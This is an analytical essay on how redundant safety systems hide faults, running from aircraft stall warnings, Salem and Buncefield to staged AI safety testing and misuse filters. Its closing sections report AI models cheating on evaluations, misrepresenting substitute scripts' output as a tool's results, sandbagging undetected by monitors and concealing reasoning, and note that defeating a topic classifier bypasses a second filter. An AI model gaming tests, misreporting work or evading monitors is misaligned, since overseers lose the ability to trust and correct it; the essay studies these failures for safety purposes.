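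| **Show "warning unavailable"** | The crew could have known that silence didn't mean recovery | Possible only if a second signal showed that the relay was wrong | Possible only if the software checked whether the alert was enabled |
| **Hold the last valid state** | The warning would have continued through the stall | No help, because the last state was silence | No help, because the alert had never worked |
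| **Use a better enabling signal** | For example, whether the aircraft is in flight | For example, two independent ground signals | Remove the condition |

A message that a warning is unavailable reveals a failure that would otherwise stay hidden, but pilots still have to notice the message. On Air France 447, the display for fault messages had room for seven lines, and the messages changed quickly. Several systems had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but no message reported this. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for such cases. Pilots that busy could easily have missed another line about the stall warning.

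Holding the last state would have suited Air France 447 much better, because the warning was sounding when the data became invalid and nothing afterwards showed that the stall had ended. A European design rule, CS 25.207(c), already requires something close to this. Once a stall warning starts, it must continue until the angle of attack has fallen back to roughly where the warning began. Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) discussed the rule on the PPRuNe forum, where Owain Glyndwr argued that it effectively prohibits a cut-off based on speed.

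The drawback is that a held warning can be false. A gust might set it off briefly just as the airspeed data fails, and it would then continue until the data came back. In the earlier incidents that the BEA studied, the longest continuous loss of valid airspeed was three minutes and 20 seconds. A false stall warning could last that long, and a crew that believed it might put the aircraft into a needless dive.

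A better enabling signal avoids this choice. The main reason to silence a stall warning at low speed is that the aircraft might be on the ground, where its sensors have no useful airflow. Switches on the landing gear can detect directly whether the aircraft is on the ground, and a stall doesn't affect them. But Spanair's warning probably depended on a ground signal of this kind, and a single relay may have been enough to disable it. Two independent signals would be safer. If they disagreed, the computer could leave the warning on and report the conflict to the crew, who would have a reason to ask for a repair before take-off.

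## Redundancy that hides faults

Two independent ground signals would have protected Spanair's take-off warning better than one relay, but a second unit can also hide the failure of the first. Suppose the acid works fits two switches to its tank, and either one can close the filling valve when the level gets too high. If one switch fails, the other still closes the valve the next time someone overfills the tank. Nobody has a reason to inspect the failed switch, so staff go on believing that both work.

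Engineers call spare units of this kind *redundancy*. The better the spare works, the less the first unit's failure shows.

### Three units that vote

Some systems use three units and act only when at least two agree. If the works had three level gauges and sounded the alarm when two read high, a single faulty gauge could neither cause a false alarm nor block a real one. For the same reason, a gauge could fail without anyone noticing.

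Suppose each gauge has an independent 1% chance of missing a high level. The trio misses one only if at least two gauges fail, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. Now suppose one gauge has silently stuck at a normal reading. The other two must then both work, so the trio misses about 199 high levels in 10,000. That is about 67 times as many as when no gauge is stuck, and about twice the 100 that a single working gauge would miss.

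The voting computer can prevent this by reporting any gauge whose reading differs from the others. A gauge stuck at two metres will show a different reading as soon as the level moves. Simple on-off switches are harder to compare, because a dead switch and two working ones all show "not high" until the level is high. Only a proof test or a real overfill would reveal the dead one.

### When a standby takes over

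Other backups sit idle until the primary unit fails. For the backup to help, something has to detect the failure and switch the backup in. Reliability engineers write the chance that the whole system works as

R = Rp + c(1 − Rp)Rs

Rp is the chance that the primary works, Rs is the chance that the standby works when called on, and c is the chance that the system detects the primary's failure and switches to the standby. The formula assumes that the two units fail independently.

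Suppose the primary and standby units are each 99% reliable. In 10,000 uses, the primary fails 100 times. If c, the fraction of those failures in which the standby takes over, is 1, the standby fails once, and so does the system. If c is 0.9, the standby never starts in 10 of the 100 cases and fails in about one of the other 90, so the system fails about 11 times instead of once.

| Chance of detecting the failure and switching (c) | System failures in 10,000 uses |
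|---|---|
| **1** | 1 |
| **0.99** | 2 |
| **0.9** | 11 |
| **0.5** | about 50 |
| **0** | 100 |

At c = 0.9, even a perfect standby would only reduce the failures from 11 to 10. Raising c to 0.99 with the original standby would reduce them to 2. Grab samples at nuclear stations are such a standby, and c is the chance that staff know the monitor has failed.

The figure for the standby may also be too generous, because an idle unit needs its own proof tests to stay anywhere near 99%.

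### Salem, February 1983

A person can also be the backup that hides a fault. At the Salem nuclear station in New Jersey, an electric current held the control rods above the core of Unit 1. The current passed through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop and stop the chain reaction.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. An undervoltage device acted when it lost power, and a shunt device acted when it received power. The automatic protection system used only the undervoltage device, while the operators' manual control used both, according to the NRC's analysis of the events, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

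On 22 February 1983, the reactor was starting up, at 20% power, when the water level in its steam generators fell rapidly. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened because the latches in the undervoltage devices had jammed. About three seconds later, operators responding to the falling water level shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators focused on the reasons for the manual shutdown and missed the breaker failure, and workers then restarted the reactor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*.

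On 25 February, at 12% power, the same thing happened, but this time 25 seconds passed before the operators acted, which made the failure much harder to overlook. When staff reviewed both events, they found that the breakers had also failed on the 22nd. The operators' quick reaction that day had prevented harm, but it had also made the automatic shutdown appear to have worked.

The NRC later estimated a 0.23% chance of core damage for each event, or 0.46% for the two together. It assumed a 10% chance that operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand. With a 1% chance, the estimate would be ten times lower. The NRC also did not adjust for the reactor's low power, which may have made the events less dangerous.

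Earlier breaker failures had given warning. On 6 January, one breaker at Salem's other reactor stayed closed after a shutdown signal, but the second opened and dropped the rods. An operator noticed the closed breaker, according to *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*, another NRC analysis. A similar failure had occurred during a test the previous August. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* adds that the NRC and Westinghouse, which made the breakers, had also received reports of one breaker failing in pairs like these.

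After the February events, the NRC required stations to analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting and to be able to record enough data to check that their safety equipment had worked. On reactors made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox, the automatic signal now had to operate the breakers' shunt device too. The NRC's *Issue 75* summarises these changes.

This made a shutdown more reliable, but it also made a jammed undervoltage device easier to miss, because the shunt device would open the breaker anyway. The NRC dealt with that problem by requiring independent tests of the two devices. Salem's owner proposed testing each undervoltage coil every 31 days, according to Houston's NRC memorandum *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*.

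### Failures with a shared cause

Salem's two breakers failed together twice in three days, which would be very unlikely if their faults were unrelated. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause makes several supposedly separate devices fail. The NRC attributed the one at Salem to wear from improper maintenance of the undervoltage devices.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that workers had applied an unapproved lubricant to the breakers after a failure in January, and that the lubricant may have contributed to the sticking. If so, the repair for one failure helped cause the next. Maintenance is a common source of shared faults because the same people usually treat both units the same way.

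The simplest way to include this in a calculation is the *beta-factor model*. It divides each unit's failures into those that are independent and those that affect every unit at once. The shared portion is β. If q is the chance that one unit fails, the chance that a pair fails is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 1% and β is zero, the pair fails once in 10,000 uses. If β is 10%, it fails about 11 times in 10,000. A third identical unit would only reduce that to about 10, because the shared causes would still make all three fail together. Here, a pair that shares one failure in ten is as harmful as a standby that misses one failure in ten.

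In the NRC's analysis of Salem, one breaker has a modeled 0.15% chance of failing. If it fails, the other has a 19% chance of failing too, so the chance of losing both is about 2.8 in 10,000. If the failures were independent, that chance would be about 2 in a million, more than 100 times lower.

Engineers often use values of β between 1% and 10%, but the right value is hard to know because joint failures are rare. The model also treats every shared cause as disabling all the units, although dirt or wear might disable only two out of three.

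The idea predates 1983. In February 1969, E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee that advised the US government on reactor safety, pointed out that a common cause could prevent an automatic shutdown, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*.

### The Buncefield explosion

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had a gauge with three alarms, set at successively higher levels, and a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority, Britain's joint safety and environmental regulator for major hazards, describes how all of these failed.

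At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The tank kept filling, but the reading stayed the same, below all three alarm levels. Three alarms could help a supervisor who missed the first one, but they were no better than one when the gauge stuck. In the beta-factor model, their β for gauge faults was 100%. The supervisors routinely relied on the alarms to control filling, so they had no reason to act when none sounded.

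The high-level switch didn't use the gauge, but it had been disabled by the way people left it after testing. It had a test lever with three positions:

| Lever position | Effect |
|---|---|
| **Raised** | Tests the alarm circuit |
| **Horizontal** | Normal operation |
| **Lowered** | Disables the switch when it is guarding against a high level |

The lever had a lowered position because customers could also install the switch to detect low levels. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. After a proof test, the lever could stay in the lowered position or fall into it, leaving the switch useless within minutes of passing.

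Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, but nobody died. The fire lasted five days.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell. Nobody identified the cause. Supervisors logged only some of the faults, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge was failing.

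The gauge and the switch failed for different mechanical reasons, so a β based only on their hardware would have been low. But the same contractor maintained both, and the same managers failed to track faults in either. The Competent Authority points out that each device's unreliability increased the site's dependence on the other. Staff knew in early April 2004 that the tank's previous high-level switch was broken, yet they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived on 1 July. A nearby petrol tank had run without a high-level switch for at least nine months.

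The control screen also showed a red emergency stop button, which should have closed the valves on the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that.

Comparing the gauge's reading with the flow of petrol could have exposed the stuck gauge, because the level in a tank being filled should not stay constant unless petrol is leaving at the same rate. However, the supervisors couldn't see the flow in the pipeline filling Tank 912, and they didn't know that it increased from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data.

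### Can redundancy make a system less safe?

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen used the term "fallacy of defence in depth" for a problem in systems with many layers of protection. A single fault does no visible harm, so nobody has to correct it, and more faults can build up until an ordinary mistake or breakdown gets past every layer. Buncefield fits this description well. The gauge stuck 14 times before the night of the accident without causing an explosion, so staff could treat each occasion as a nuisance.

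The political scientist Scott Sagan went further, and argued that adding protection can make a system less safe overall. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) concerns proposals to put more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gives three ways in which more guards could reduce security:

- **Common-mode error:** an extra guard can introduce a danger that defeats the other guards, for instance by helping a thief from the inside. If one guard in 1,000 would do this, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a force of 100 has about a 10% chance.
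- **Social shirking:** each guard may be less careful because others are also watching.
- **Overcompensation:** managers may take greater risks because they feel better protected.

Something like the last two happened at Buncefield. Motherwell relied on the switch's manufacturer to explain the padlock, and the depot relied on Motherwell to understand the switch. Supervisors sometimes let petrol rise past the gauge's highest alarm, although the Competent Authority attributes this to a shortage of storage space rather than confidence in the backup.

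There is stronger evidence that redundancy can backfire than that it often does. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real sites behave that way. *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn) replies that Sagan's arguments only prove the need to think carefully about the number of guards. Extra guards could still bring a large benefit, as Sagan acknowledges.

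The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of how much behaviour would have to change. If a single unit fails 100 times in 10,000, a pair with a β of 10% fails about 11 times. The pair would lose that whole advantage if staff let each unit's failure rate rise from 1% to about 6.5%. That seems unlikely where people test both units and repair them promptly, but quite believable at a depot where the gauge stuck about once a week and the switch was often disabled.

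Designers can also use redundancy to find faults by comparing the units' readings or positions. At Salem's other reactor in January, the operator could tell something was wrong because one breaker was open and the other was closed. With only one breaker, the fault would have been just as obvious, but the automatic shutdown would have failed. Comparing the units raises c in the standby formula.

Comparing redundant parts is much less useful when a common cause makes them fail in the same way. In February both breakers at Unit 1 stayed closed, so comparing them would have shown no difference. Staff could only have found the fault by checking the breakers against something else, such as the time of the automatic signal. At Buncefield, the three alarms all used one level reading, so comparing them could not have revealed an error in it.

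### Rules that limit hidden faults

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for new airliner designs that took effect on 26 September 2024, directly limits latent (hidden) failures. Before this, the regulations did not prevent the FAA from approving an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a disaster.

The rule requires designers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise to minimise how long they last. A latent failure is significant if it could combine with other failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic result. The rule exempts designs that would still meet the main safety requirements if the latent failure had already happened.

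Stricter limits apply when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection against faults is impractical. It must also show that the combined probability of the latent failures that could pair with any one active failure is no more than 1 in 1,000. Finally, if a latent failure has already happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be "remote", which engineers usually take to mean no more than 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

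These tests add to an older requirement that a catastrophe be "extremely improbable", usually taken as no more than one in a billion flight hours. All three designs below just meet that requirement, because the probabilities in each row multiply to one in a billion.

| Chance that the hidden fault is present | Chance per hour of the second failure | Result under the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10** | 1 in 100 million | Fails: too many aircraft carry the hidden fault |
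| **1 in 1,000** | 1 in a million | Passes |
| **1 in a million** | 1 in 1,000 | Fails: an aircraft with the hidden fault is in too much danger |

In the first design, one more failure would cause a disaster on one aircraft in ten, although the average risk across the fleet would look excellent. The limit on hidden faults also affects inspections. A part that fails silently once in a million flight hours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed after 1,000 hours. Inspections needed to control such failures were previously industry practice, and the rule makes them mandatory.

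The FAA first proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to every significant latent failure that a designer couldn't eliminate, unless meeting the limit was also impractical. The avionics company Garmin objected that this would be burdensome when a disaster also required several other failures. The FAA moved the broader limit into its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, as one possible way to comply.

Carmakers use a different measure. ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, has a *latent-fault metric* for hardware:

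1 − (rate of latent faults ÷ rate of all faults that can't cause the hazard alone)

A latent fault here is one that could contribute to a hazard in combination with another fault and that neither the car's safety mechanisms nor the driver would detect in time. The engineering blog Systems Synapse gives the example of a backup sensor that fails silently while the main one still works. The blog's simplified formula has a different denominator from the standard's, so it can give a different score. The standard's targets rise with the danger, from 60% at level B to 80% at C and 90% at D, the most demanding level.

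Suppose a steering controller has 1,000 faults per billion hours, of which 10 could each cause the hazard alone and 99 are latent. Its score is 1 − 99/990 = 90%, which just meets the level D target. After 10,000 hours of driving, about one car in 1,000 would have a latent fault if nobody had found and repaired any.

Because the metric is a ratio, a controller with ten times as many faults of every kind would also score 90%, but about one car in 100 would carry a latent fault. The standard therefore also has targets for the overall rate at which random hardware failures cause the hazard. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published by In Compliance, explains that systems at levels C and D have to meet these targets unless the manufacturer uses an alternative method that the standard allows.

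These calculations depend on engineers knowing how the equipment can fail and how often. The latent-fault metric covers random hardware faults, such as a sensor that burns out. It would not have counted the missing padlock at Buncefield, because the switch itself was in working order.

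## Staged testing of AI models: what the first stage decides

Developers of AI models rarely have failure rates like these for their safety tests, but some of their testing and monitoring depends on an early result. A cheap test can determine whether experts study a model, and a fast filter can determine whether a slower one examines a conversation. Grading and the reading of test records can also stop after an early judgement.

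### Capability thresholds as triggers

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy on severe risks from their models. All three policies list dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards when the company finds that a model has them. The companies differ more on whether the result of a less intensive test determines if they run a thorough one.

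Google has the clearest rule for when a model must be assessed. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm if nobody added safeguards. Google assesses every new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, whatever the model scored on cheaper tests. The only exception is for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

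For later versions of the same model, the full assessment is a conditional check. Google repeats it only if two things are true:

- the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better
- Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk

Staff examine versions of the model at the end of each round of later training. They consider the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

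Reassessment requires both conditions to be true, as the stall warning did on Air France 447. If staff correctly recognise each condition 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will reassess 81% of the versions that need it. They are probably most likely to miss a version that has gained one narrow, dangerous skill while its general scores have barely changed. The light tests could catch such a version, but the framework makes them optional.

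Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the one just before, so small improvements add up against a fixed baseline. This avoids a problem with the NRC's moving average for coolant leaks, which can hide a slow rise because the average rises too.

The full assessment has its own trigger, called an alert threshold. Google sets it below the critical level to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level and bring in experts "as needed". If the model is still far from that level, Google may move the threshold. Google may also adjust the threshold or test more often if models are improving faster than expected. Moving a threshold after a false alarm is reasonable, but Google would have no matching record of cases where the threshold failed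 to give a warning.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a schedule. Version 3.4, in force since July, doesn't fix in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks it can't yet specify them. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, whatever their scores. Three further checks do wait for a trigger:

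| Conditional check | Trigger |
|---|---|
| **Extra analysis of a public model** | Anthropic determines that it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed |
| **Analysis of an internal model within 30 days** | Anthropic determines that it could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those it has analysed |
| **Compulsory external review** | A Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and the public version leaves out important information |

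Anthropic makes most of these judgements itself, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review at any time.

If Anthropic wrongly decides that a public model doesn't pose significantly greater risks, the schedule of Risk Reports limits how long the model goes unreported. A Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after the date it describes would wait almost seven months at most for the next report. Internal models have no such limit, because a Risk Report has to include them only if Anthropic has already determined that they pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic makes that determination automatically for models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. An internal model whose risks Anthropic underestimated could stay out of every report until its public release.

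Anthropic has already had trouble with a trigger that was hard to assess. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy tied capability levels to required safeguards. One threshold, AI R&D-4, covered automating entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is still a conditional check but has a much lower trigger. It published one of these reports for Opus 4.6.

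The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two kinds of test that could easily form a gate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, describes them as cheap "scalable evaluations" and less frequent, more rigorous "deep dives". OpenAI presented the scalable evaluations, which are automated, as a way to keep up with more frequent model updates while its experts continued the deep dives.

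In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety testing, OpenAI both ran automated biology tests and had seven experts each spend three to five hours with the model.

A badly chosen gate could have kept OpenAI from learning what the agent could do. On 350 questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. If OpenAI had called in experts only when that score rose, it would not have consulted them. The experts it did consult rated the agent's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and saw substantial potential for it to help people who already had laboratory experience. Outside testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that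 depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

A first stage that used all the automated tests might well have triggered the next stage anyway, because the agent got the highest score among OpenAI's models on a test of laboratory protocols. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the safeguards for "High" capability as a precaution, reasoning that small increases from one model to the next could add up to cross that threshold.

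OpenAI also combined the two kinds of evidence for its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August warning to internal evaluations and expert assessments, which together led OpenAI to conclude that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High.

Google and Anthropic define their triggers without estimating how many dangerous models the triggers would miss. Sensitivity, the share of dangerous models that a test catches, would be hard to measure because a developer needs a set of models that it knows to be dangerous, and very few exist. If there were five and a test flagged them all, its apparent sensitivity would be 100%, but a test that catches only 55% of dangerous models would still flag all five about one time in 20.

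Some known errors can also lead to misses, because a score that is too low makes a trigger less likely to fire. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, but thought this was unlikely to have mattered much. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores for ChatGPT agent as probable lower bounds, since better tools or prompts could have raised them.

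### Filters that choose which conversations to examine

Once a model is in use, developers also have to catch people who try to misuse it. ChatGPT agent had two filters for biology, which ran in sequence. A fast classifier checked whether text was about biology. If it was, a slower reasoning model checked whether the text contained dangerous help and whether the user could safely see it. OpenAI applied the system to all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

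The first filter looks for a topic, not for danger, so its output is an enabling signal like the one from the car's seat sensor. OpenAI published figures for both filters:

| Filter | Recall (sensitivity) | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic classifier** | 96.0% | 73.7% | Text resembling ordinary traffic |
| **Reasoning monitor** | 83.8% | 64.7% | Deliberately difficult cases, labelled by biology experts |

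Precision is the share of flagged items that were correctly flagged, so about one in four texts that reached the reasoning monitor were not about biology. OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted the extra work. Viola and Jones took the same approach with the lenient first stage of their face detector.

The two recall figures come from different material, so multiplying them to get 80% doesn't show how much dangerous content the pair catches. The monitor's test included attacks that an earlier version had missed, so 83.8% is probably too low for typical dangerous requests. The classifier's 96% covers all biology, including school homework, and OpenAI didn't report a separate figure for dangerous biology. The labels for that test were also synthetic. If the system that produced them missed the same disguised biology as the classifier, 96% would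 be too high.

With those cautions, a rough calculation shows how much the gate might matter. ChatGPT agent had also been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and it gave a safe answer to 87.9% of difficult prompts from specialist testers. At that rate, 121 of every 1,000 such prompts would get an unsafe answer. If the classifier catches 96% of these answers, about five skip the monitor. The monitor misses about 19 of the rest, so about 24 reach the user. If the monitor read everything, about 20 would reach the user. In this case, improving the monitor would help much more than removing the gate.

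The answer changes if people disguise the subject. If the classifier recognised only 70% of the unsafe answers as biology, 36 would skip the monitor and about 50 would reach the user.

If the classifier decides that a text isn't about biology, the monitor never reads it, so an attacker has to defeat only one of the two filters. OpenAI's statement that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and "all layers of system protection" is therefore too strong for these filters. Scanning a conversation at several points gives the classifier more chances to recognize the topic, though it may make the same mistake each time.

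OpenAI has other ways to learn about missed attacks. It pays selected researchers to find reliable ways around the safeguards, and it watches social media for reports of other workarounds. When a report arrives, staff check whether the filters missed the attack. These methods don't depend on the topic classifier, but they find only the attacks that someone reports.

OpenAI has since extended tiered filtering in its GPT-5.6 family, released in mid-2026, by adding classifiers that monitor the internal activity of the two larger models while they write an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also states that the company scans "certain conversations" and blocks unsafe outputs. NeuralTrust, a security company and so not a neutral source, describes a topic classifier for biology and cybersecurity, followed by a reasoning model. It says that when the new classifiers detect a suspicious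 pattern, the answer pauses while a separate check determines whether it should continue. The 2025 recall figures don't carry over to this system, which has different models and more subjects to recognise.

In October 2024, Anthropic outlined a filter with a different trigger. In one possible version, a small, cheap model would scan content and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. The small model would have to judge whether content was dangerous, which is harder than recognising biology, and it might fail to pass on a subtle attack that only the more capable model could detect. Anthropic planned this filter as one of several layers, alongside real-time classifiers on prompts and answers.

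OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, looking for misaligned behaviour by the model itself, so no topic filter has to flag a conversation first. The company does this even though it takes significant computing power.

### Graders that stop at a refusal

A safety test has to score thousands of answers. One way to reduce the work is to judge first whether the model complied with a harmful request and rate the harm only if it did, which makes the compliance judgement the trigger for the harm rating.

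Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 900 and openly helps with 60. In the other 40 cases, it begins by declining but then supplies much of what the tester asked for. If the grader counts those 40 answers as refusals because of their opening words, it rates the harm in only the 60 openly helpful answers and reports a failure rate of 6% instead of 10%. The error isn't visible in the results because the 40 answers have no harm score.

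The problem is worse with agents because they act as well as write. An agent might use a tool to carry out a harmful step and then decline the request in its closing message, and a grader that reads only that message would record a refusal.

The simplest remedy is to rate every answer for harm, which is roughly what OpenAI does in the tests it describes for GPT-5.6. For disallowed content, it mainly measures whether the output breaks the relevant policy. In tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), the score depends on whether the answer meaningfully helps someone do harm. A refusal followed by dangerous instructions should therefore fail, if the grader recognises the instructions.

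OpenAI also applies an automatic grader to ordinary conversations that nobody has flagged. It takes a uniform random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and labels the results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, this method predicted about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating an existing model and comparing the result with that model's real traffic, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. That comparison tests the simulation more than the grader, because if the same grader labelled both sets, any violation it can't detect would be missing from both.

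Refusals can block capability tests as well. A model that declines every question about viruses scores zero however much it knows, and a score of zero won't trigger an expert study. OpenAI therefore gave its biology experts a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, without the usual refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a partial version of this step, in which OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the testers. Even without those filters, a model can still refuse because of its training.

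### Which transcripts people read

An evaluation run is one session in which a model attempts a task. Its transcript records the model's messages, tool use and any visible reasoning. Transcripts can be very long, and a large test produces thousands, so it is natural to read only those with a surprising score or a flag from an automatic filter.

This rule can miss a model that passes a test without doing the task. The transcript would show this, but testers have no reason to read it after a pass. They are more likely to read the transcripts of failures, because they want to know whether a broken tool caused them. If they fix the faults that lower scores but never look for those that raise them, scores will drift upwards.

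METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a clear example in June 2026. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks, and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

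The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failure (METR's standard rule)** | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discard the run** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as success** | more than 270 hours | METR gives none |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

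METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

The standard rule works only for cheating that METR detects. An undetected cheat counts as a success, so 11.3 hours could be too high even under the strictest treatment, and METR doesn't report what share of cheating it detects. Cheating also doesn't necessarily show that a model is unable to do the task. A model that took a short cut might have completed the task honestly if the short cut hadn't been there, and scoring it as a failure would then make the estimate too low.

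A rule of reading transcripts only when a score looks odd would probably have caught this, because nobody would have believed a result of 270 hours. But the rule is best at finding cheating on a scale that is hard to miss anyway. If another model cheated on just a few tasks and its score rose from 11 hours to 14, the increase would look like ordinary progress, and nobody would read the transcripts.

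People who watch a run can catch things that a score leaves out. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a biological design tool, the agent failed to install it, wrote its own substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. The testers saw this, but an automatic grader that checked only for a plausible final output might have recorded a success.

### What staging saves

Developers have good reasons to start with automated tests. OpenAI points out that it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and each improved version could in principle need new testing. Automated tests can run on every version. Expert testing is harder to repeat because specialists in dangerous viruses are scarce, and there are security reasons to limit how many people explore a model's most dangerous abilities.

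A short expert study takes little of the experts' time, though. The seven experts who tested ChatGPT agent spent a combined 21 to 35 hours with it. Even if OpenAI repeated that for 50 versions a year, it would need at most 1,750 hours, roughly one person's working year. A trial that measured the danger directly, by following novices through weeks or months of laboratory work with and without a model's help, would take far more work. A developer can't run one for every version, so a short first stage is a sensible way to choose the few versions that warrant it.

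A developer can also make up for a weak first test by setting a low threshold for expert study. The study then starts well before a model becomes dangerous, so moderately underestimating the model's abilities does no harm. Google's alert thresholds work this way. But it is hard to know how low the threshold should be. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model grew large enough to be dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, which it thought posed little risk while capabilities were improving smoothly.

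### When a model recognises the test

A low threshold protects against ordinary measurement error, but less so against a model that recognises when it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and changes its behaviour. Such a model may deliberately score below its real ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

The model itself produces the result that determines whether anyone looks further. The thyroid laboratories have a similar problem, because a failing pituitary gland can produce a normal TSH reading, which cancels the second test. Suppose a developer calls in experts when a model scores at least 60% on a dangerous-skills test. If a model could score 75% but answers only 55% of the questions correctly, the experts never examine it. Repeating the test won't help if the model underperforms each time, and neither will adding similar tests, because it would underperform on those for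 the same reason.

Evaluation awareness can also distort a test of behaviour. A model that acts carefully whenever it recognises a test gives testers no reason to inspect it more closely, but it could behave differently in real use.

The evidence from 2026 is clearer about whether models have these abilities than about how often they use them. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but published no rate. OpenAI tested Astra by pushing it to evade its monitors, including chain-of-thought monitors, which are automated readers that search a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. Astra could sandbag without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

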